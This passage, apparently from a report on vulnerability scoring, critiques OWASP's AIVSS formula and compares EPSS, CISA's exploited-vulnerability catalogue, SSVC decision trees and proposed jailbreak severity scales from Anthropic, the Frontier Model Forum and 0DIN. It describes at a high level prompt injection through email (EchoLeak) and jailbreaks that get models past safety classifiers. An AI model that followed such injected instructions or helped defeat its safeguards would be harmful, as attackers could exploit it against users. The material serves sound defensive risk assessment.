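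Some of this behaviour would make sense if the inputs were probabilities, because the AIVSS formula combines them like the chances of two independent events. Suppose a burglar can enter a building through the front door, which has a 21% chance of being unlocked, or through a window, which has an independent 63% chance of being open. The chance of getting in is 1 − (0.79 × 0.37), or 71%. Goal manipulation has a CVSS score of 2.1 and a k of 0.63, which the formula combines in the same way to give 7.1. CVSS version 3.1 also combined its three impact ratings by this method. But a CVSS score of 2.1 doesn't mean a 21% chance of anything, and the two AIVSS inputs aren't independent, since an agent's reach can raise both its CVSS score and its factors.

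The formula also shows which scores need frequent updates. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that organisations can keep up, because OWASP wants a reassessment whenever a change may affect the system's risk. Westcott works for Spektion, which sells a different approach based on monitoring software as it runs. He counted 555 stable releases of the coding agent OpenAI Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them required a new assessment, an organisation would have to rescore the same flaw at least 15 times in that period.

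Much of that work would make little difference for severe flaws. If a flaw's CVSS score stays at 9.4 and its defences stay the same, changes in the agent's factors can move the AIVSS score by at most 0.6 and cannot take it out of the Critical band. At a CVSS score of 2.1, changing a single factor by half a point moves the AIVSS score by about 0.4. An owner with limited time could therefore check whether new abilities affect the CVSS scores, then concentrate on mild flaws in agents that keep gaining abilities.

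### What the mitigation factor does to the floor

The sum of the CVSS score and the uplift can't exceed 10, so the mitigation factor also sets a maximum score. The maximum is 8.3 with partial mitigation, which rules out a Critical rating, and 6.7 with strong mitigation, which also rules out High.

The AIVSS score for tool misuse falls from 9.9 to 8.2 with partial mitigation and to 6.6 with strong mitigation. The 6.6 is 2.8 points below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". The AIVSS score reliably stays at or above the CVSS score only when the mitigation factor is 1.00. For the office assistant, which has a factor sum of 6.0, strong mitigation gives any flaw with a CVSS score above 5.4 an AIVSS score lower than its CVSS score.

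A less severe flaw can still end up above its CVSS score after the reduction. Westcott gives an example with a CVSS score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7.0 and partial mitigation. The uplift is 2.716, and (6.0 + 2.716) × 0.83 rounds to 7.2. With a CVSS score of 9.0 and the same factor sum and mitigation, the result would be 8.0, one point below the CVSS score.

The mitigation factor reduces the whole score, but OWASP's reason for the limit of 0.67 concerns only the agent's contribution. OWASP argues that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's abilities, because agents behave in ways that tests can't fully anticipate. In the tool misuse example, strong mitigation removes 3.3 points, although the agent's abilities had added only 0.5. It can still be reasonable for defences to take a score below its CVSS starting point, and the Environmental metrics in CVSS can lower a score too.

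Applying the factor only to the uplift would preserve the floor, but strong mitigation would then lower the tool misuse score only from 9.9 to 9.8, which is far too little for a defence that keeps attackers away from the agent. A better formula would have to distinguish defences that stop attackers from exploiting the flaw from defences that limit what the agent does afterwards.

In the current formula, the choice among three mitigation levels can change the score more than all ten factors combined. Moving from partial to strong mitigation lowers the tool misuse score by 1.6 points, while setting every factor to 0 would lower it by only 0.5. The team that built the defences may want to rate them as strong, so OWASP requires evidence and makes an AI security lead responsible for validating the inputs. Where possible, a strong defence must also "fail closed", meaning it blocks the agent's action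 if the defence itself breaks.

OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on while designing the framework. It plans to calibrate the value with data from real deployments and invites the community to review it. Even a small revision could change a flaw's severity rating. At 0.70, the most severe flaws would score 7.0 under strong mitigation, so they could be rated High again.

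Other methods give defences more credit than AIVSS, whose strongest defences still leave two-thirds of the score. *Risk scoring*, a guide for the MAESTRO framework for finding threats to AI agents, rates risk from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical) and multiplies the rating by 1 minus the mitigation's progress. A half-finished defence therefore lowers a Critical risk to Medium, and a complete, tested defence reduces it to zero. AIVSS's caution is sensible for agents, because even a defence that passed every test may fail against an instruction the testers didn't think of.

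### Whether the arithmetic makes sense

An ordinal scale only ranks items. For example, finishing places in a race show who came second and third, but not how many seconds separated them. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. Assessors should therefore not average scores across findings. One flaw at 9.9 and another at 2.1 average 6.0, the same as two flaws at 6.0, although only the first pair includes an emergency.

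The same objection applies to the numbers that go into the formula. CVSS v4.0 scores come from experts' rankings of groups of flaws, and subtracting a score from 10 makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. The factor levels are also ranks, and nothing shows that the steps between them are equal. OWASP says the decimals in a score reflect "the mathematical rigour of the amplification calculation", but careful calculation can't determine the distances between ranks.

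The tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids arithmetic for this reason. Its guide describes CVSS scores as ranked labels and notes that the distance from 2.0 to 5.0 isn't the same as the distance from 4.0 to 7.0, even though both are three points.

This can change which flaw an owner fixes first. Suppose one agent has a factor sum of 6.5 and a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.2. A second agent has a factor sum of 3.0 and a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0, which gives 7.9, so the first flaw has priority. Now suppose FIRST had spaced the groups in the High band differently, keeping every flaw in the same order but giving the second flaw a CVSS score of 7.8. Its AIVSS score would be 8.4, and the owner would fix it first, even though neither the flaws nor the agents had changed.

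OWASP replies that assessors should use the severity bands and ignore small differences within them. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical and deserve equal priority, while 6.8 (Medium) and 7.2 (High) deserve different priorities. Bands are easier to reproduce than decimals. In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight independent raters matched the original assessor's band in 111 of 120 ratings, although the study used the older 0.5 formula, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum.

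Agreement on a band shows that people can apply a method consistently, but it doesn't justify the method's arithmetic. The bands are based on the calculated score, so problems in the calculation can affect them too. In the office assistant, a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 gets 8.7 (High), but the alternative spacing raises its CVSS score to 7.8 and the result to 9.1 (Critical). In the goal manipulation example, lowering one factor by half a point also changes the band, because the result falls from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

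Even so, the formula ranks some pairs of flaws correctly however the scales are spaced. When two flaws have the same threat multiplier and mitigation, the one with the higher CVSS score never gets the lower AIVSS score if their factors are also the same. If their CVSS scores are the same instead, the one in the more capable agent never ranks lower. The spacing matters when one flaw is technically worse and the other is in a more capable agent, which is also where AIVSS is most needed.

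Exact weights may matter less when several ratings are similarly high or low. *SkillVetBench* rates agent skills from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. It gives double weight to how easily someone can redirect the skill, how far harm spreads and how dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. Data sensitivity and irreversible actions get a weight of 1.5 because they overlap with CVSS. A skill for controlling Windows scored 8.0 out of 10 under this scheme and would score the same with equal weights. An arbitrary choice of weights therefore doesn't distort every result, though it could still affect the scores of other skills.

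Methods that avoid arithmetic also have to weigh a flaw's severity against other concerns. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* sorts findings first by whether an assessor has confirmed the relevant AI risk, and only then by CVSS severity. A Low flaw linked to a confirmed risk therefore comes before a Critical flaw linked to a risk that nobody has evaluated. CERT/CC lists all 27 combinations of three ranked inputs (exploitation, the agent's capability and the importance of what it can affect) and assigns each combination one of four levels of urgency. Someone still has to choose the level for every combination, but a critic can challenge one choice without changing the others.

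Adding and multiplying ranks is therefore defensible as a policy for making trade-offs, though not as a measurement of harm. But a policy needs reasons for its trade-offs, and some of the AIVSS formula's trade-offs are odd. Raising one factor from 0 to 1 has the same effect as adding about two CVSS points in the goal manipulation example, but less than half a point in the tool misuse example. This difference follows from the gap formula, and OWASP doesn't explain why an agent's abilities should count for so much more when the flaw is mild.

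### Restricting the agent before patching the flaw

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises owners to restrict the agent first, by reducing its autonomy, limiting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. It says patching the flaw alone won't materially reduce the AIVSS risk.

The goal manipulation example fits this advice, with an uplift of 5.0 on a CVSS score of 2.1. If the owner clears the assistant's memory after each session and prevents it from changing its own goals, the factor sum drops from 6.5 to 5.0 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 5.9. A partial fix that lowered the CVSS score to 1.0 would lower the AIVSS score only to 6.7. Restrictions can also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. This is a good reason to use them against prompt injection, which usually has no complete fix.

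The advice is less convincing for an ordinary bug. A library in the assistant might leak a harmless detail and have the same scores as the goal manipulation flaw. Updating the library removes the problem entirely, so the owner would have no reason to take away the assistant's memory first. The formula can't represent the benefit of a complete fix, because entering a CVSS score of 0 still gives 6.3. The owner has to close the finding instead of rescoring it.

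A large uplift is also a poor guide to which agents need restricting, because it may only mean that the CVSS score was low. The agent in the tool misuse example has more dangerous abilities than the online assistant, but its uplift is just 0.5. Its access to internal systems has already raised the CVSS score to 9.4, so the factors can add little. Removing that access could prevent much of the harm, but the owner couldn't tell this from the size of the uplift.

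## EPSS, exploited-vulnerability lists and decision trees

CVSS and AIVSS mainly rate how much harm a flaw can do. Three other methods give more weight to what attackers are doing. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely someone is to try to exploit a flaw soon. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees that end in an action, such as a repair deadline, instead of a number.

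### Predicting exploitation with EPSS

An EPSS score is the estimated probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit a particular CVE in the next 30 days. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. FIRST updates the scores daily, and each CVE has the same score no matter who runs the affected software.

The model uses facts about each flaw, such as its type, its CVSS answers, any published exploit code, and whether it is in the KEV catalogue. It also uses dated records of attempted attacks from partners who run intrusion detection systems and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers). The SANS Internet Storm Center counts about 1,400 inputs. FIRST uses a machine-learning technique called gradient boosting to find which facts tend to precede attacks, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. To test the model, FIRST trains it on 12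 months of past data and compares its predictions with data from the following two months.

The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* a performance of 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would get 1 and a random one about 0.025.

Older results are easier to relate to a security team's work. They compare EPSS with a common rule, which is to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more:

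| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes spent on exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more, October 2023 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 0.1 or more, October 2023 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CVSS 7 or more, at the release of version 4 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, matched to the CVSS rule | 6% | About the same | 47% |

The 2023 figures come from FIRST, and the others come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which uses a cutoff chosen to catch roughly as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule. With that cutoff, a team would do about an eighth of the work for similar protection. FIRST doesn't recommend a particular cutoff, because a team with few staff may accept more missed flaws than a hospital or bank would.

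These figures come from EPSS's developers and use the same kind of attack records that the model is trained on. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) instead tested version 4 against additions to CISA's catalogue. It used EPSS and CVSS separately to select 5% of newly published CVEs, based on the scores available 30 days after publication, and counted how many in each selection CISA added in the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, and the CVSS selection included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS selection included 3 of 11 and the CVSS selection included 4.

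The 2026 result is too close to favour either system, partly because so many flaws had the same CVSS score. The researchers filled the last 589 places from 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8, picking the ones published earliest. Other choices could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 catches. In 2025, even the best choice would have given it only 9, compared with 16 for EPSS. EPSS still missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed.

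EPSS also can't help with a flaw that attackers use before it has a CVE entry. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 275 exploited CVEs, 22.4% of those it examined, had no EPSS score until after their exploitation was known.

For an ordinary bug in an AI product, EPSS should work about as well as it does for other software. Prompt injection is harder to score because the attack may leave little for the sensors to detect. An attack using EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, arrives as an email in plain English and takes effect inside a service that Microsoft runs. A honeypot that imitates a vulnerable server would never receive it. If most prompt injection goes unrecorded, it will look rare in the data used to train EPSS, and a low score may reflect missing data rather than low danger.

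### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three criteria a flaw must meet to be added to the KEV catalogue. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and owners must have a clear remedy, such as installing an update or removing a product that its maker no longer supports. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even if the target was a honeypot, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not.

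Prompt injection can fail all three tests for inclusion in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Many cases never get a CVE identifier. CISA describes exploitation as running malicious code without the owner's permission, which fits poorly when an agent follows instructions in an email using its own legitimate tools. And when a supplier fixes a hosted assistant on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, customers have nothing to install.

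The catalogue does include flaws in software that people use to build and run AI systems:

- In March 2026 CISA added CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows and AI agents.
- In September it added flaws in LiteLLM, which passes requests to many different language models, and in Starlette, a web framework. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists both.
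- In November it added a flaw in MONAI Label, an AI tool for annotating medical images. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the attackers' own AI agents had discovered it.

All of these are products that an owner installs and can update, so they fit CISA's criteria. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and puts the actual risk of exploitation at 4.2%. A total like this can combine very different problems, so a low overall rate wouldn't show that prompt injection is rare. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, separates flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself from flaws that have nothing to do with AI.

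CISA uses the catalogue to set deadlines for federal civilian agencies. Under a 2021 order, agencies generally had 14 days to fix a newly listed flaw, regardless of the risk it posed to them. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced that order, along with a 2019 order that based deadlines on severity bands. Under the new directive, BOD 26-04, deadlines depend on KEV status and three other facts about the flaw and the system it affects. CISA made the change partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

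The deadline for fixing a flaw can be short even if its severity score is modest. On 20 November CISA added four flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave agencies three days to fix them. Three had CVSS scores of 9.8, but the fourth, in an SAP product, had a score of 6.5 (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*).

### Walking through an SSVC tree

SSVC has different trees for different people. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that a software maker considers the impact on its customers when deciding which patches to issue, while a company running the software considers its own exposure and business. The new federal deadlines also form an SSVC tree, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents as four yes-or-no choices:

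- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

The answers lead to these deadlines:

| In KEV | Exposed | Not automatable, partial | Not automatable, total | Automatable, partial | Automatable, total |
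|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Suppose a federal agency runs n8n on a server whose login page is open to the internet. The n8n flaw lets anyone with an ordinary user account run commands on the server. The agency starts in the bottom row because the flaw is in the KEV catalogue and the server is exposed. An assessor could reasonably call the attack not automatable, because the attacker needs an account first. The technical impact is total. The agency therefore has three days to install the update and must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

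Before CISA listed the flaw in its catalogue, the agency would have had 14 days under the same tree. Taking the server off the internet would extend the deadline to 14 days, even with the flaw listed.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that, for every CVE, CISA publishes all the answers except exposure, which agencies determine themselves. In a trial at one large agency, only 1% of cases had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive's release, to meet the deadlines in full.

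The tree is simple partly because it leaves out what the system is for. A server that books meeting rooms gets the same deadline as one that pays benefits. Other SSVC trees include how much an organisation's mission and people's wellbeing depend on the system, but this factor can outweigh everything else. When *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* applied such a tree to Microsoft flaws, this factor strongly influenced the priority of exploited flaws, while the fact that they were exploited made little difference.

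An owner can use an SSVC tree for an AI flaw that has no CVE identifier, but someone has to answer the tree's questions, and exposure is hard to judge for an agent. For example, an assistant on an internal server might read email from the public. Tenable treats a system as exposed if outsiders can connect to its network address. Outsiders can't connect to this server, but any of them can email the assistant an instruction. For a prompt injection flaw that is automatable, gives total control and isn't in the KEV catalogue, the deadline is three days if the assistant is exposed and 60 days if it isn't.

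Like CVSS, SSVC makes some allowance for attacks that work only occasionally. It rates technical impact as partial if an exploit has only a low random chance of giving the attacker total control. CERT/CC doesn't define how low the chance must be, but an injected instruction that works once in twenty attempts might qualify.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

The CVE Program has a working group on AI, which Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates to August 2024. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe the group's draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers. The playbook covers prompt injection and flaws in which loading a model file runs code hidden in it. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves.

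This favours flaws in a particular product, like EchoLeak, over the general weakness of language models to prompt injection. Board members asked for clearer guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They were still deciding whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, so it had not become a binding rule.

In practice, AI vendors make many of these decisions. In its assignment policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) commits to assigning CVE identifiers to security flaws that outsiders report in its products, if the flaws could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes flaws that OpenAI finds through its standard internal security processes. It would also exclude a flaw that exists only because a customer gave its own agent too many permissions, since the fault isn't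 in an OpenAI product.

The CVE Program has also drafted advice for researchers who use advanced AI to look for flaws. Under the draft, they shouldn't assign an identifier if attackers could reach the flaw only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support or that has little real-world relevance. This is sensible for ordinary software, where AI tools can produce large numbers of theoretical bugs. But for agents, it could leave a dangerous combination of tools that the supplier doesn't support but customers use without an identifier.

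A flaw without an identifier gets no EPSS score, can't enter the KEV catalogue and has no published answers for the federal decision tree. Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers for AI problems also delays repairs.

### A draft tree for AI agents

The AIVSS project is working on an SSVC tree that would avoid this dependence on CVE identifiers. CERT/CC hosts the draft, which has three inputs with three levels each.

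Exploitation is rated as none, public proof of concept (which includes any well-known method of attack) or active. The agent is a copilot if humans closely oversee it and it can't execute code, a specialist if it has considerable freedom within one area, and a prime mover if it has broad autonomy and can direct other systems. The impact is contained if it is limited to something like one user's data, significant if it would disrupt a major business function, and critical if it would threaten the whole organisation or public safety.

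| Agent and impact | No known exploit | Public proof of concept | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist, contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist, significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
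| Specialist, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means during routine maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means sooner. Because prompt injection is a well-known method, an assessor would normally start in the middle column, where no flaw can be deferred.

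The draft is far from finished, with a placeholder for an introduction and "Defer" defined only as "Defer". It also doesn't account for what the flaw itself allows. A leak of a library's version number and a complete takeover would get the same decision if they occurred in the same agent and exploitation had progressed equally far. In a prime mover with critical impact, both would need immediate repair.

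This is a good reason to use the tree alongside a score. A team could use the tree to decide how soon to act, then use CVSS or AIVSS to order the flaws within each level of urgency and to spot trivial ones that the tree rates too highly. According to Spektion, OWASP offers a combined AIVSS-SSVC calculator. But version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS document has no section on SSVC, so teams have little guidance on what to do when their results conflict.

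EPSS could also be an input to such a tree. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* proposes several ways to use EPSS probabilities in SSVC decisions. For agents, this would help mainly with flaws in the surrounding software, which are more likely to have CVE identifiers and to leave traces that sensors can detect.

### One flaw under each method

The n8n flaw is an ordinary software bug in a tool that can run agents, so all of these methods can assess it. Suppose the federal agency uses its n8n server to run an agent that reads emails from the public and updates benefit records without approval. The agent's ten AIVSS factors sum to 6.0, and it counts as a specialist with significant impact. Nobody has installed the update or added defences.

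| Method | Result | What it tells the agency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 | 9.9 or 8.8, depending on the scorer | An attacker with an ordinary account can do severe damage |
| CVSS v4.0 | 9.4 (Critical) | The damage can spread to connected systems |
| AIVSS v0.8 | 9.8 (Critical) | The agent's abilities add a little to an already Critical flaw |
| EPSS version 4 | 3.5% a week after publication, 64% after 30 days | Attempts to exploit the flaw soon became likely |
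| KEV catalogue | Listed on 11 March 2026 | Attackers have used the flaw |
| Federal SSVC tree | 3 days and a forensic check | When to finish the repair, and that a break-in may already have happened |
| Draft SSVC tree for agents | Immediate | The agent needs attention before routine work |

Martinuz and Ceravolo supply the version 3 scores, the EPSS probabilities and the catalogue date. The v4.0 score assumes High impacts on both the n8n server and the systems connected to it. AIVSS then adds (10 − 9.4) × 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.36, which raises the score to 9.8 after rounding.

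The methods differ most in how their results change as new information arrives. EPSS had reached 64% by 18 January, more than seven weeks before the KEV listing. When a flaw goes from having a public exploit to being under attack, its AIVSS score in this example rises only from 9.7 to 9.8, while the draft tree for agents moves from out-of-cycle to immediate. Once CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, the federal deadline drops from 14 days to three.

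If the agency instead found that its agent obeyed instructions hidden in emails from the public, it would have much less information. It could still work out CVSS and AIVSS scores and answer the questions in both trees itself. But unless someone assigned the flaw a CVE identifier, the EPSS and KEV rows would stay blank, even if attackers were exploiting the flaw.

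## Other severity scales built for AI

CVSS, AIVSS and the decision trees all start from a weakness in a deployed system, but some newer scales assess other things. Several organisations rate techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. One research team grades what an agent did in a test, and another scores failures of AI systems in general, including those that involve no attacker.

### The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak rating

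A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help that its developer meant to block, such as help with a cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the rating's three dimensions: the capabilities an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy.

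In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members announced an agreement to share certain kinds of information, including jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have since exchanged information covered by the agreement. A company that learns of a jailbreak in a competitor's model could use a common severity rating to judge how urgently to test its own model.

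A jailbreak rating measures something different from an AIVSS score. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm usually falls on someone else, who may never have used the model. AIVSS is meant for cases like EchoLeak, where the user was an innocent employee and the damage depended on what Copilot could access. A jailbreak can be dangerous even if the model has no tools, because the model's answer may be all the attacker needs.

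Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July, soon after export controls on its Claude Fable 5 model ended. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Publications* page, and three of the draft's four axes closely match the Forum's dimensions. The two scales therefore probably share an origin, but the Forum may have changed the levels or how they combine.

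### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker's existing tools already do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
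| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

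The Forum's "scope" appears to correspond to breadth, and its "ease of deployment" to ease of weaponization. The Forum's rating has no separate dimension for discoverability.

Capability gain needs its own axis because getting past a safeguard doesn't always produce anything dangerous. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block harmful requests. Anthropic intends them to block ransomware and exploit development, and to allow debugging and installing patches. As a safety margin, they also block many tasks between those extremes that mostly help defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. A jailbreak that only gets the model to help with one of these tasks has defeated the safeguard without giving an attacker much.

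Capability gain also depends on how much of the output is usable. Suppose a jailbroken model lists twenty possible flaws in a program and only one is real. If an expert has to work out which one, the score falls, because the attacker still needs the skill the model was supposed to replace. If a simple automatic test can find the real flaw, the nineteen errors matter much less. CVSS has no comparable way to account for output that is only sometimes correct.

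The axis can undervalue help for beginners. Anthropic distinguishes output that accelerates experts from output that only helps beginners, and reserves the top score for expert-level work or a significant gain for experts. But beginners far outnumber experts, so a technique that lets thousands of beginners run a moderately harmful attack could do more total damage. Breadth and ease of weaponization account for part of this difference. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes the test more broadly, counting a technique as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

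### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. AIVSS has no such rule, so a flaw with no impact can still get a Medium score.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 one. Adding scores can make sense on such a scale because adding points can correspond to multiplying their effects. For example, if each extra point on any axis doubled the expected harm, two more points of capability gain and one more of breadth would mean eight times the harm. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which does not imply that every point has the same effect.

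Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A jailbreak that helps experts a great deal but is hard to find can therefore get the same total as a weaker one that anybody can look up. Both may deserve the same urgency today, but the consequences of misuse would be very different. Capability gain is closest to severity and discoverability mostly measures likelihood, so the total mixes severity with risk, as AIVSS does.

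Another drawback of discoverability is that the score depends partly on what the person who found the jailbreak does with it. A jailbreak gets 0 on this axis if a trusted researcher reports it privately and the full score if the same researcher publishes it, although the model's response to the technique hasn't changed. This makes sense for deciding how fast to react, but is less suitable for comparing how badly two sets of safeguards failed, because a developer would look better if the people who found its jailbreaks kept them private. A rating without discoverability, as the Forum's appears to be, would suit that comparison better.

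The provisional level is a floor. An assessor may raise it if the axes underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- The model has already produced something severe, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk.

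Defences can only lower an AIVSS score. Jailbreak levels work the opposite way, because the lack of a fix can raise a jailbreak's provisional level but the existence of one can't reduce it. This rule makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower level after scoring a finding, but it doesn't help if the provisional level is too high. It also moves the argument to the axis scores, where an optimistic assessor can still score a point too low before the floor applies.

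### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the Java logging flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given attackers a large advantage. Today any scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produces the same model behaviour provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0. The flaw's CVSS Base score, however, has stayed at 10.0 because it describes what Log4Shell does to a vulnerable server.

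A jailbreak's level can therefore go out of date when another developer releases a model, even if the jailbroken model has not changed, so a rating needs a date and a statement of which tools the assessor compared the jailbreak with. AIVSS scores need revising mainly when the agent, its defences or the threat changes.

Publicity can also raise or lower a jailbreak's level. It raises discoverability when attackers learn of the technique, but lowers capability gain when they learn of the vulnerability the jailbroken model found, because they no longer need the model to find it. In AIVSS, publicity can only raise the score, through the threat multiplier.

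Anthropic's baseline is reasonable for a developer deciding what to block. If every widely available model can find a certain kind of bug, refusing to find it mostly hinders defenders. But the baseline creates a problem if several developers have equally weak safeguards. Suppose five models can all write a dangerous exploit once jailbroken. An assessor would find little capability gain in any of them if the other four jailbroken models count as tools the attacker already has, but a large gain in each if the assessor counts only what the other models do with their safeguards working. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", and that last phrase could be read either way. A shared industry standard would need to specify whether jailbroken models count as existing tools, because otherwise a failure common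 to the whole industry could look minor at each company.

### Who assigns the level

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a standard way to describe severity and prioritise their response. Anthropic says a common scale would let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. Both arguments depend on people accepting whoever assigns the severity level.

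At present, AI developers usually have the final say over reported vulnerabilities. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI companies listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings, and decide alone when to update the safeguards. Gleave has unusually good access as the leader of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies, but Gleave's work would also benefit if companies had to take findings more seriously.

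A published scale would narrow disputes about whether a jailbreak is "serious". A researcher and a company may find that they agree on breadth and differ only on capability gain. They could then test whether other tools achieve the same result. The company would still have an advantage, because it knows more about what its model can do without safeguards and can see how people are using it.

A developer doesn't necessarily choose the lowest score. Microsoft, for example, scored EchoLeak higher than the National Vulnerability Database did, and anyone could compare the two because both vectors were published. If a company rates a jailbreak privately, there is no second score, and the researcher who found it may be unable to publish the details safely.

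Bounty programmes such as 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, can provide an outside rating. 0DIN scores each technique from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors the technique affects, how well it works across subjects, and how dangerous the output is. Researchers can also run standard tests that check a model's answer for specific dangerous content. In at least one of these tests, for a biological weapon, an answer must score at least 70% for 0DIN to accept it for a bounty.

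0DIN and Anthropic define breadth differently. Anthropic counts the cyberattack tasks that a technique helps with, while 0DIN counts models, vendors and subjects. A technique that works on one company's model and helps with every stage of a cyberattack scores high on Anthropic's breadth axis and low on 0DIN's measure of vendor impact. A technique that makes a dozen companies' models repeat widely known attack methods could score high on vendor impact, but Anthropic's scale rates it CJS-0. 0DIN's bounty programme serves many vendors, so it has reason to value a technique that affects all of them.

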